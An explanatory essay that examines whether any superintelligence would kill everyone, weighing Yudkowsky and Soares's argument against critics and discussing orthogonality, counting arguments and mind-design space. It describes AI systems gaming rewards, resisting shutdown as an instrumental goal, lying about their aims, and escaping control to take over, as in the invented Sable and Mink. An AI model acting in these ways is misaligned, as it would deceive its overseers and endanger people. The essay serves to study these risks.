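# Would any superintelligence kill everyone, or only some kinds?

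## Superintelligence, goals and extinction: the terms of the question

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems, that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. Some researchers, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill every person on Earth. Their critics reply that many kinds of superintelligence are possible, and that what happens to people depends on which kind they build.

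### What the word covers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to bring the term "superintelligence" into use. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), a short essay that came before his 2014 book of the same name, uses the term for a general intelligence far better than the best human brains in every important area of thought, including invention, strategy and persuasion. A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence also need not be conscious. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for AI catastrophe by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, notes that those arguments require only systems that are very good at the tasks useful for gaining power.

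In the book Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example is an emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation at ten thousand times human speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times human speed gets through a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. (The arithmetic holds: a millennium is about 365,000 days, and a millionth of that is just under nine hours.)

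A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, which need not be remarkable individually but together far outperform anything that exists now. Companies, governments and academic fields are weak versions of one. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, points out how slow they are. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react immediately, but the company as a whole did any thinking about theft months earlier. Some tasks are also hard to divide. Ten people searching the internet for one fact find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time.

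A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice at all, just as no number of chimpanzees could work out calculus, given any amount of time.

Bostrom thought that any of these forms could eventually produce the others (a fast enough mind could design a better one), so the form may matter less in the long run than it first appears. It is also not much of a guide to danger. The same reading-group notes list other ways such systems might differ: they could be emulations or engineered AI, goal-directed or merely reactive, nice or nasty. This report is about those differences. In this report, a kind of superintelligence is a class of systems that share features bearing on danger, such as what they aim at, whether they act on their own, and how their makers produced them. A kind is lethal if it would kill everyone once somebody built it and nothing stopped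 it. In his early essay, Bostrom left open whether superintelligence would have good or bad consequences, and suggested that the answer might depend on the initial conditions people set up, particularly the system's goals.

Present systems do not meet the definition, but they are improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). They do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs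 useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### How a company makes a model

The systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Each network consists of layers of simple units, with connections from each layer to the next. Every connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The network takes in text as numbers, each layer transforms them, and the last layer outputs a prediction. A large model has many billions of weights. They start out more or less random, so the predictions are worthless at first.

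Pre-training changes that. Developers collect and clean an immense body of text, much of it from the internet, and have the network predict each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) from the words before it. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To become good at predicting what people write, a network has to learn a good deal about the things they write about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the resulting features as patterns that the model discovers for itself rather than ones programmers code by hand.

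A pre-trained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions or doing jobs, so developers train it further. They may show it examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score sometimes reflects what human raters prefer and sometimes comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Finally, developers can surround the model with software that gives it a memory, a web browser and other tools. The resulting system, called an agent, can carry a job through many steps with little supervision.

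No one writes the system's goals into it at any point in this sequence. Developers choose the data and the scoring, and the training process sets the weights. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the network. Whether the finished network has goals of its own, and what they are, is a separate question, as Bales and colleagues stress. Developers cannot answer it by reading the weights, because the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood.

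### Final goals, instrumental goals and misalignment

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. Bales and colleagues imagine a system whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Such a system would have a use for money, which could hire research assistants or pay for computers, without placing any value on money itself. People work this way too. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of tax returns: filing one averts trouble that would get in the way of many other aims, and one would not normally say that a person has a "drive" to do it. In the same way an AI system might protect itself from being switched off without anything like a fear of death, simply because its job was unfinished. (The claim that a few instrumental goals, survival and resources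 among them, serve a wide range of final goals goes by the name of instrumental convergence.)

A system is aligned when its goals and dispositions are the ones its makers intended, and misaligned when they are not. Bales and colleagues describe two ways reinforcement learning produces misalignment. In the first, the developers score the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded a system for collecting points in a boat-racing video game, reasonably assuming that this would make it race. Instead, it steered in circles, collecting points repeatedly, and did not win. In the second, the scoring is right, but what the system learns matches it only in training conditions. One system learned to gather virtual apples, avoid monsters, and pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. When its developers put it in a world with no monsters, it kept collecting shields.

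Neither of these systems hurt anybody, and misalignment comes in degrees. A chatbot that flatters its users more than its developers would like is misaligned. Those who fear the worst hold that small faults become dangerous as a system becomes more powerful, and they often cite King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he worded it. That may be right, but it needs an argument, because a misaligned superintelligence is not lethal by definition.

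### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go together with almost any final goal. It is his reply to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would see for itself that killing everyone is wrong. According to the thesis, a highly intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only about the number of paperclips in the universe. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a very unintelligent system that might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or a highly intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid and so would not stay intelligent for long.

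The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve a monstrous end as well as a kind one. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support, but the thesis does not require it. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a system could be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

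The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in this narrow sense, but deny that it shows much. They argue that an AI system dangerous to humanity would need a richer intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. Such a system, in their view, would seek rational and ethical coherence, and so might not keep its original goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history were able to reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity. This reply seems to show that reflection does not guarantee decency, although it cannot show how often reflection would help.

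The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and does not imply that any particular combination would be easy to build. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, later defended a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in the physical universe. This is also a claim about what can exist, so neither version is enough to predict which goals a superintelligence will have.

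The thesis undercuts the hope that intelligence automatically brings goodness, but it does not support a forecast without some knowledge of the goals that real systems will end up with. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with the observation that human intentions, technical limits and training material will probably constrain those goals, which would then be far from arbitrary. Bostrom went beyond his thesis when he made the engineering claim that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That claim fits awkwardly with current methods, because developers do not directly install either sort of goal.

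Bostrom offers three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers are competent enough to give it the goal they choose, it will pursue that goal. If they make it by copying a human mind, it may inherit human motives. If neither holds, one can still ask which instrumental goals would be useful to it whatever its final goal. The first two methods only partly apply to current models. Developers shape these models heavily but cannot be sure of giving them a chosen goal, and the models have absorbed much that is human from a vast amount of human writing but are not copies of any person. Pessimists and their critics disagree about how reassuring this partial fit is.

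### Four outcomes, and a question in two parts

Writers on AI risk often use a single word, such as "catastrophe" or "doom", for very different outcomes. In their survey, Bales and colleagues count as catastrophic any globally devastating harm and any threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. They also cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that an AI catastrophe is more than 10% likely by 2070, which is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

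Human extinction means that nobody is left. An event that killed 99% of people would not be extinction, because about 80 million people would still be alive, roughly the population of Germany.

In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, which can happen with many survivors or even no deaths. An argument that a superintelligence would take over therefore does not show that it would kill everyone. The usual reasons for expecting conflict are that people might interfere with the system's plans and that they depend on resources it could use. These are reasons to disempower people, but a further argument is needed to show that they are also reasons to kill everyone.

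People could also permanently lose their influence without any AI system seizing it. Governments, armies and companies may hand decisions to capable AI systems one after another, each time for a sensible reason, until people can no longer change the course of events.

Last, there are recoverable disasters, which could kill millions of people but would leave the survivors in charge and able to rebuild. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That description fits a takeover and might fit an extinction. It could also fit the early months of a disaster that people eventually end, since a path may exist even when it isn't clear.

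The claim that everyone will die concerns extinction alone, and it raises two questions. The first is whether every kind of superintelligence threatens extinction. One harmless kind would be enough to show that not every kind does, provided that people could actually build it and would survive it. Even then, somebody may build a lethal kind as well, or build one first, so it is consistent to believe that many kinds would be harmless and that everyone will die anyway. The second question is therefore whether everyone would die if only some kinds are lethal. That depends on who builds what and in which order, and on whether people or other AI systems could stop a lethal superintelligence that was already running.

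## The argument that everyone would die, and which systems it covers

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the best-known case that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The book's central claim is narrower than its title. They write that everyone will die if any company or group builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and with about as little understanding of AI as people have today. They call a lethal outcome the default but say people can still prevent it.

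The argument has five steps: people can build a superintelligence; training will give it goals that nobody chose; those goals will leave no place for people; it will win any conflict with people; and people will not get a second try.

### Goals that nobody chose

Informed critics seldom dispute that superintelligence can be reached. *IABIED Book Review*, a survey of the arguments for and against the book, gives the usual reasons for accepting this: physics permits such a system, and there is money to be made from one. The standard evidence that general intelligence brings power is that humans had more of it than other animals and remade the world.

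The claim about goals relies on a definition of wanting from the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*. A system "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards a certain sort of outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way, whether or not it feels anything. The authors expect training to produce such wants because difficult work requires them. For example, an agent that stops at the first error message will not finish a week's worth of programming.

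Developers can score what a system does, but not the goal it is pursuing. The system that went on collecting shields in a world without monsters had learned something that fitted only its training conditions. *IABIED Book Review* describes a similar case from 2022, and calls it a pity that Yudkowsky and Soares left it out of the book. Researchers rewarded a system in a video game called CoinRun for collecting a coin that they always put at the end of the level. The system would have earned the same reward by going to the coin, the end of the level or something round. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the system still went to the end of the level, and rarely got the coin.

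This also explains the word "anyone" in the title. The authors think nobody can reliably aim a superintelligence at any goal, so it makes no difference who builds it. They are not mainly worried about a villain who orders an AI to do harm, or a careless programmer who asks for the wrong thing.

### The two aliens and Mink

A toy system in a video game is weak evidence about a superintelligence, and the book relies more on an analogy with evolution. In the story, retold in *IABIED Book Review*, two aliens try to predict what human beings will want once they have evolved. One reasons that natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, so it expects people to care only about spreading their genes, eating only what nourishes them and having sex only to produce children. The other expects people to have various desires that happened to go along with reproduction, such as a taste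 for sweet things and a love of family, and to value these for their own sake even after they learn what natural selection favoured. The second alien is right, since people sweeten their drinks with sucralose, which has no calories, and use contraception.

In the analogy, natural selection stands for the training algorithm, the spread of genes for the training score, and human desires for the goals that a trained system ends up with. A liking for sweetness helped our ancestors spread their genes as long as sweet things contained sugar, so nobody could have discovered the mismatch by watching them eat fruit. The mismatch appeared only once people could make things like sucralose. In the same way, a system's good behaviour in training would be weak evidence of what it will prefer once it can make things that did not exist during training.

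Mink, an invented chatbot trained to keep users happily talking, is an example of how this could apply to AI. If Mink became superintelligent and, by luck, wanted almost exactly what its training rewarded, it would want people who produce delighted messages. It would keep them in whatever condition produced the most, even if nobody would choose that condition. More probably, its preference would have drifted, as the human liking for sugar did, towards something that only resembles a user. Mink might want artificial conversation partners perfected for the purpose, and then it would have no use for people. It would also lie about what it wanted, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted in Scene Wiki's *mink*, so its developers could not find out by asking.

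The example is well chosen, because Mink's training is about people from beginning to end and people still drop out of the goal. Another of the book's inventions makes the same point from the other side. The "correct nest" aliens are intelligent birds who feel, as strongly as most humans feel that murder is wrong, that a nest ought to contain a prime number of stones. No human being arranges for this, and the authors think that a superintelligence would be just as unlikely to arrange for human beings to flourish. (That depends on the claim that goals with a place for people are a tiny target among all possible goals.)

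Chapter 5 of the book responds to hopes that people might survive anyway. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review in the magazine *Asterisk*, lists the hopes the chapter considers: people might be useful to the AI, they might trade with it, some altered variety of human might be useful, people might make good pets, or the AI might not care enough to kill them. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* answer most of these by arguing that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

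But inefficiency gives a system a reason to kill people only if the system wants as much as possible of something. People who prefer sucralose to sugar, for example, have not tried to destroy the world's sugar cane. Mink becomes lethal because it wants an unlimited number of perfect partners, so it would always rather have the land and energy that humans use. The story includes no argument that Mink's desire would be limitless, and whether training would produce a system of this kind is a separate question.

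### Is evolution the right comparison?

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares say that training and evolution both blindly adjust something internal until the outward behaviour meets a requirement. They do not claim that the two processes are the same.

Natural selection and training adjust very different things, however. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how selection works. Animals in each generation learn throughout their lives, in what adds up to many billions of small steps, then die, and everything they learned is lost. Because some had more offspring than others, the balance of inherited traits shifts a little. Natural selection therefore affects the contents of a mind only indirectly, by adjusting the genes that set up a brain and its ways of learning.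 Experience then shapes those contents. A training algorithm adjusts the network's own connections, and the adjustments stay. Its natural counterpart is what happens in one person's brain as he or she grows up.

Pope is directly arguing against the idea that AI abilities will leap ahead as human abilities once did, but the point applies to goals too. If training resembles upbringing, it matters how often children come to value what their parents and teachers reward. They often do, but not reliably, and a child starts with inherited feelings that a network lacks. The comparison therefore supports at most a worried guess. Other critics prefer to compare training to animal breeding, in which a breeder watches each generation and chooses the next with an aim in mind. People whose ancestors had been bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least across the present range of human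 ability, and the breeding might fail only far beyond that range.

Collier also points out that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking, and that when they have misbehaved, their motives have not looked very alien. The authors reply that a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and that a system can likewise learn to predict and imitate friendliness without being friendly. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, they accept that this training makes love and kindness more prominent in an AI's thinking, but deny that it makes the AI pursue those things as people mean them.

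That reply seems right about what is possible, but it does not show that a system that has learned to imitate friendliness will probably be unfriendly. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book as holding that we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want outside the training context. If that is the premise, we don't know what such a system would want, and a confident forecast of death needs another argument. The evolution example does show that a process of this general type can produce goals at odds with the score, but it is only one case, and how well it matches AI training is disputed.

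### Winning, with no second try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would easily defeat humanity. They illustrate this with a story about an AI named Sable that escapes its developer's control and takes over. Whether a real AI could do the same is a separate question. Max Harms, a novelist who works at MIRI, notes that they deliberately kept Sable from improving itself very much until after people had lost control, so that the story wouldn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

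Engineers normally get difficult things to work by watching them fail and trying again. The last step in the argument is that the authors think a failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. Collier replies that this assumes a sharp break between the systems people can study now and the one that could kill everyone. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one attempt. In his answer to her on the forum LessWrong, Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Lessons from earlier spaceflight would help people deflect it, but they would still have only one attempt. He sees work on weaker systems as similar practice, on a related and probably easier problem.

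A participant in the same discussion put the premise more carefully, saying that people have one chance to align the first system they would lose control of if it were misaligned. This version does not mention superintelligence, and it holds only if there is such a system. Another participant doubted that there would be one, and expected AI systems to take over responsibilities gradually over many releases, with people correcting faults between them. Someone else objected that a gradual process can pass the point of no return without anybody noticing. So the premise depends less on a superintelligence's internal workings than on how suddenly it arrives and what is already in place to contain it.

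### What "it" refers to

"It" in the title could mean at least three things: every possible superintelligence, every superintelligence that people build with present methods, or a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world.

Reading (a) is stronger than anything the authors claim. They limit their claim to superintelligence built with something like current techniques and current understanding. *IABIED Book Review* reports that they also think people could in theory engineer an AI to value what humans value. Harms says that, to his understanding, both men think a wiser and more knowledgeable civilisation could and should build a safe superintelligence.

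Some of what they write does support (a). *IABIED Book Review* quotes a passage that describes a mature AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Collier notes that the book cites the fact that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted" as evidence that they will have strange goals. Yet she says Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand, because he expected its values to change drastically as it improved itself. A different way of building AI might avoid the danger if it comes from the present method, but would hardly matter if it comes from superintelligence as such. Harms answers that the old worry was never only about values changing. As he recalls, it was that nobody knew how to write the right values into a machine, or how to write a procedure that would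 arrive at them. That makes the position consistent, and it also shows that the argument rests mostly on a lack of understanding, so a new technique would help only if its designers understood much better what it would produce.

Harms himself proposed reading (c). He wrote that "it" is "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world", and that if anyone builds one by accident while trying to build an aligned one, it will take over. This is nearly true by definition, though a capable system might not try to take over, and a takeover could leave survivors. But the description of the system already includes most of what critics dispute, so a reader who accepts the claim learns nothing from it about the chance that a given company will build such a system.

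Clara Collier replied in the same thread that she saw no reason to assume every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She thought some of the obstacles could not be overcome by thinking alone. The biologists she had asked doubted that an AI could do the biological engineering in stories like Sable's without long rounds of physical experiments. She called takeover a "two-place function", meaning that it depends on both the system and the world it faces, so no level of intelligence guarantees it. There may be a wide range in which AI systems outperform human experts but still cannot overthrow humanity alone, and what happens in that range depends on how people and other AI systems respond. Collier's objection counts against (c) as a reading of the title, since the word "superintelligence" does not imply the ability to take over.

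A commenter in another forum thread offered a different reading of the book's title, in which "it" means where things are heading by default. On this reading, a researcher with an alignment method that works has good reason to reject the book's thesis if every developer would adopt the method in the normal course of events. If even one company would not, then perhaps the researcher's own system was never part of the "it". This is a fair point about what one careful developer can achieve for everyone else. As a reading of the title it is too convenient, because it excludes any superintelligence from the claim as soon as somebody shows that it is safe. It also turns a claim about what these systems are like into one about the least careful company.

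The two sides do disagree about the remaining claim, (b), which is how reviewers have generally read the book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book's central claim is that everyone will die if technology companies succeed at their current plans. But (b) can be read narrowly or widely. The narrow reading is that a superintelligence built with only today's alignment methods would kill everyone. Harms rejects this reading as a defence of the book, because what matters is how good the methods will be when somebody builds the system. Collier agrees that the authors mean to cover future methods too. Another participant added that the authors mean methods that could exist soon, and that they do not think superintelligence must remain lethal forever.

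In the wide sense, (b) is partly a forecast that people will reach superintelligence before they learn to choose what it wants. Harms thinks it may be easy to predict that a godlike, misaligned system would crush humanity, but hard to predict the state of alignment science when the first superintelligence arrives. Another participant, closer to the authors, rated it a "medium call" that research on capabilities will outrun research on alignment. Neither treats the forecast as certain, and whether it is right determines which kind of superintelligence people will build.

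### "Will" and "might"

The authors defend such forecasts by separating easy calls from hard ones. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their example of a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers will come up, but anyone can predict that a particular ticket will lose. Similarly, they do not claim to know what a superintelligence will want, only that it will not be something people can live with. The comparison is sound up to a point, but a lottery's organisers fix the number of possible results and make them equally likely, and nobody has done this for the goals that training produces.

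Another answer to the charge of overconfidence comes from a defender of the book, who says its authors argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by modern methods, not that readers should have a particular level of confidence in this, such as more than 90%. The distinction is real, because someone who says that a bridge will collapse under a lorry is making a claim about the bridge, and we can examine the reasons for it without first asking how sure the speaker is.

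But the reasons still have to be strong enough for the outcome. Collier remarks that the book does not have the title *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*, and says that she would agree with that one. To show that present methods *will* fail, it isn't enough to give reasons why they could. In reply Harms conceded that the book does not show that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, and said that he would be surprised by a reader who started without Yudkowsky's level of confidence and had acquired it by the end. He had taken the book to be giving the argument for why superintelligence will kill everyone, without promising a watertight proof. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are harsher, and say that a book with this title ought to be full of evidence for it and is not. (They have a stake in the matter.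 Their own critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.)

### The argument as a safety case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with evidence for each part. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used this format to restate the book's argument that a system would be dangerous. Their top claim is that a superintelligence built with current techniques causes "civilisational catastrophe", a weaker claim than that everyone would die. It depends on four subclaims, all of which have to hold. The last column is this report's assessment of how far each subclaim depends on the kind of system, which the restatement doesn't cover.

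| Subclaim | What it asserts | Does it depend on the kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Capability grows with computing power and data, and no barrier stops it short of superintelligence | Little: one kind within reach is enough |
| Unaligned | Developers cannot specify or inspect trained goals; the system seeks power; indifference to people is enough to kill them | Almost entirely |
| Overpowers | The system gains a decisive advantage and escapes containment | Partly: also on its surroundings |
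| Irreversible | Nobody recovers from extinction; misalignment stays hidden until control is lost | Only the part about hiding |

The subclaim "Unaligned" combines three claims, any of which could be false of a particular system. Its makers might be able to inspect its goals. It might not pursue long-range goals, in which case the usual reason for seeking power would not apply. Or it might care about people a little, or want only a limited amount of something. The concealment described under "Irreversible" requires a system that has something to hide and can tell when people are watching. A superintelligence without lasting goals of its own might still fail badly, but it would have no reason to wait for a good moment to act.

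Barrett and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that the book assumes present training practices and doesn't cover other methods that might produce better aligned systems. They mention a 2026 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for an AI that makes honest predictions and has no stake in the results. They note that several sets of assumptions are therefore possible, even though the top claim sounds universal.

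Because all four subclaims must hold, modest doubts about each add up. If each were 90% likely and they were independent, the conclusion would be about 66% likely. Being 95% sure of the conclusion would require being nearly 99% sure of each subclaim. The subclaims are not really independent, since a system that hides its aims well is also more likely to escape containment, and this raises the combined probability. A 66% chance would be a terrible risk, but it would not justify saying that everyone "will" die.

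Barrett and colleagues also sort safety arguments by how well anyone can check them, from arguments about existing systems that can be tested to arguments about systems unlike any before. They put the book's superintelligence in the last group, where nobody can check the answer or the argument against experience, and reviewers can only judge the quality of the reasoning. In such cases, they generally advise making decisions that increase understanding, through step-by-step development or gradual deployment. Collier could accept that advice unchanged. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, it would work only until someone built a system that people could not contain, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which system that will be.

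## The space of possible superintelligences and what its size can show

Part of the case for expecting a lethal superintelligence is much older than Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The argument is that there are enormously many ways to build a mind, and human minds are only a few of them, so a mind built by people who don't know how to set its goals will probably want nothing that humans want. The premise is hard to deny, but whether the conclusion follows is a surprisingly awkward question about probability.

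### From Sloman to Karpathy

The philosopher Aaron Sloman named the idea in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in the space the animals that have lived on Earth, any extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every form of AI that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, reports that Sloman wanted researchers to stop dividing the world into things with minds and things without, and to compare what various systems can do and how their workings explain it. Sloman was not writing about danger. He also thought the space had gaps rather than being continuous.

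In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI using a map of possible minds. In the description that Yampolskiy quotes, a tiny circle in one corner of a huge sheet holds all human beings, a slightly larger circle around it holds all biological life, and the rest of the sheet is "minds-in-general". The term "AI" covers nearly the whole sheet. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to start, says people often make the mistake of asking about AIs as if they were a strange tribe across the river with its own customs. AIs are not a single group with shared customs, so the answer to most questions about what AI will do may be that it depends on the design.

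Yudkowsky's map of possible minds is not drawn to scale. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, a recent attack on this whole way of thinking, Gyges observes that minds people have some real chance of making, directly or indirectly, fill about half of the drawing. They would be a tiny fraction of all possible minds. Most possible minds will never exist, because nothing would ever produce them.

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy adds language models to the same picture. He treats animal intelligence as a single point, or a small cloud, shaped by natural selection. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world and leave descendants, so they evolved fear, anger and strong drives for power and status. Developers train a language model to imitate human text and then to score well on sets of problems, and they choose among versions partly by which one keeps users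 coming back. Karpathy thinks this produces a system that is hungry for approval and uneven in ability, since failing at a task never meant death. These descriptions are loose, and "hungry" is a metaphor, but they shift the question from how many minds are possible to which ones a given process tends to produce.

Karpathy's comparison is mostly about origin, which is one of at least five ways in which designs could differ that bear on danger. The most obvious is goals. Yampolskiy allows for minds with one final goal, with many goals of different priority, with goals that change at random, and with none at all, which would not be motivated to do much. Designs also differ in agency, meaning whether a system acts on its own over long periods or only answers when somebody asks it something. They differ in scope: one system might concern itself with everything that will ever happen, and another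 with a single power grid until Friday. As for unity, a superintelligence might be one mind, a crowd of copies, or a group of dissimilar systems that check each other. (Yampolskiy even considers minds that run inside other minds.)

Yampolskiy lists minds by origin, including those copied from existing minds, those that evolved and those that were designed, but present models fit none of these categories neatly. Nobody writes the finished network, just as nobody wrote the human brain, but developers choose the training target, and most of the training data is human writing.

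If each of the five had only two possible values, there would be 32 kinds of superintelligence. There are vastly more individual designs, and some writers have tried to draw conclusions from the number of designs alone.

### All, some and most

Arbital supposes that designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices. Each choice doubles the number of possible designs, so there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 of them, a number with about 301 million digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. The supposition is reasonable, since a network with 100 billion 16-bit weights has 2^1,600,000,000,000 possible settings.

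A claim that every design has some property fails if one design lacks it, so it has 2^1,000,000,000 chances to be false. A claim that at least one design has the property has just as many chances to be true. The entry concludes that claims about all possible AIs are much more dubious than claims about some.

The argument from the size of the space is as good a reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence always brings kindness as it is to anyone who thinks that every superintelligence would kill everyone, because the arithmetic is the same for any property. Arbital also includes the hopeful point that people may be able to find a special design that lacks an unwelcome property even where most designs have it.

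The number of possible minds doesn't by itself refute a claim about all of them. For example, no possible mind can send a signal faster than light, however many designs there are. Someone could therefore still hold that all superintelligences are deadly, given a reason why great intelligence leads to killing whatever the goal. But the people most likely to want that conclusion will find it hard to defend, because they usually accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. If that thesis is true, some possible superintelligence presumably has human welfare as its final goal.

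Claims about only some designs are easier to defend but less informative. A harmless superintelligence helps people only if they can find it, and a lethal one is a threat only if something would produce it. Gyges mentions the Boltzmann brain, a complete brain that forms by chance, which is possible in principle but irrelevant to anything people might build. People want to know which kinds of superintelligence are likely. Arbital's number has no bearing on that, and the entry allows for claims about what most designs are like but makes none.

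### From "most goals" to "probably"

The counting argument is meant to fill this gap. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a critical essay from May 2026, gives roughly this version of it. A superintelligence will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals, and people could survive only a tiny fraction of them. Unless there is good reason to think that training strongly favors those goals, the superintelligence will probably have a different one, and everyone will die.

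Yudkowsky and Soares give a narrower version that counts only the motives a system could have while still doing well in training. An online supplement to their book, on why a trained AI might not want what its developers intended, gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might care about moving its arm smoothly, approving looks, bright colours, or, most likely, a whole collection of such things. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a system that had become much more intelligent and could do as it liked.

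Both versions infer a probability from a number of goals. That inference requires a probability measure, a rule that assigns a probability to each region of a space of possibilities. The rule for a fair die is that each face is equally likely, and few people notice they are using it. When the possibilities are minds, the resulting probability depends almost entirely on which rule is chosen.

Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by imagining a mind with a favourite number, copying it, adding one to the copy's favourite number, and repeating this forever. Although he uses the proof for something else, the same steps produce infinitely many kind superintelligences from one devoted to human welfare, and infinitely many murderous ones from a murderous one. Neither collection is larger than the other. Nor can all of these superintelligences be equally likely, because infinitely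 many equal probabilities add up to zero or infinity, never one. A cap on size, such as a trillion bits, makes the total finite, but most of the strings of bits under the cap are not minds, and no developer picks evenly among them.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates a source of trouble other than infinity with an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the edge, and then draws a straight line across the circle at random. The puzzle is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

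One way to draw the line is to join two random points on the edge of the circle. If one point is at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the opposite third of the edge, so the answer is 1/3. Another way is to pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius. The line is long enough when the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2. A third way is to pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line. The point then has to lie within a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4. Each method treats different things as equally likely, and none is a better interpretation of "at random" than the others.

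The share of possible superintelligences that are lethal depends on whether we count broad kinds or individual designs. Suppose, for illustration, that a kind of superintelligence is lethal only if it has the wrong goal and acts on its own. Then a quarter of the 32 broad kinds are lethal. Counting individual designs gives a different share, because there are far more wrong goals than right ones. That share might be about half, or close to the whole if designs that act on their own have more parts that can vary.

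In the discussion under the essay, a defender of counting arguments answers that friendly goals get a tiny share on almost any measure, unless somebody has put a lot of very specific information into it. The essay's author replies that this is itself a counting argument, applied to measures. The author argues that, of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain, yet a selection process can produce legs without much difficulty.

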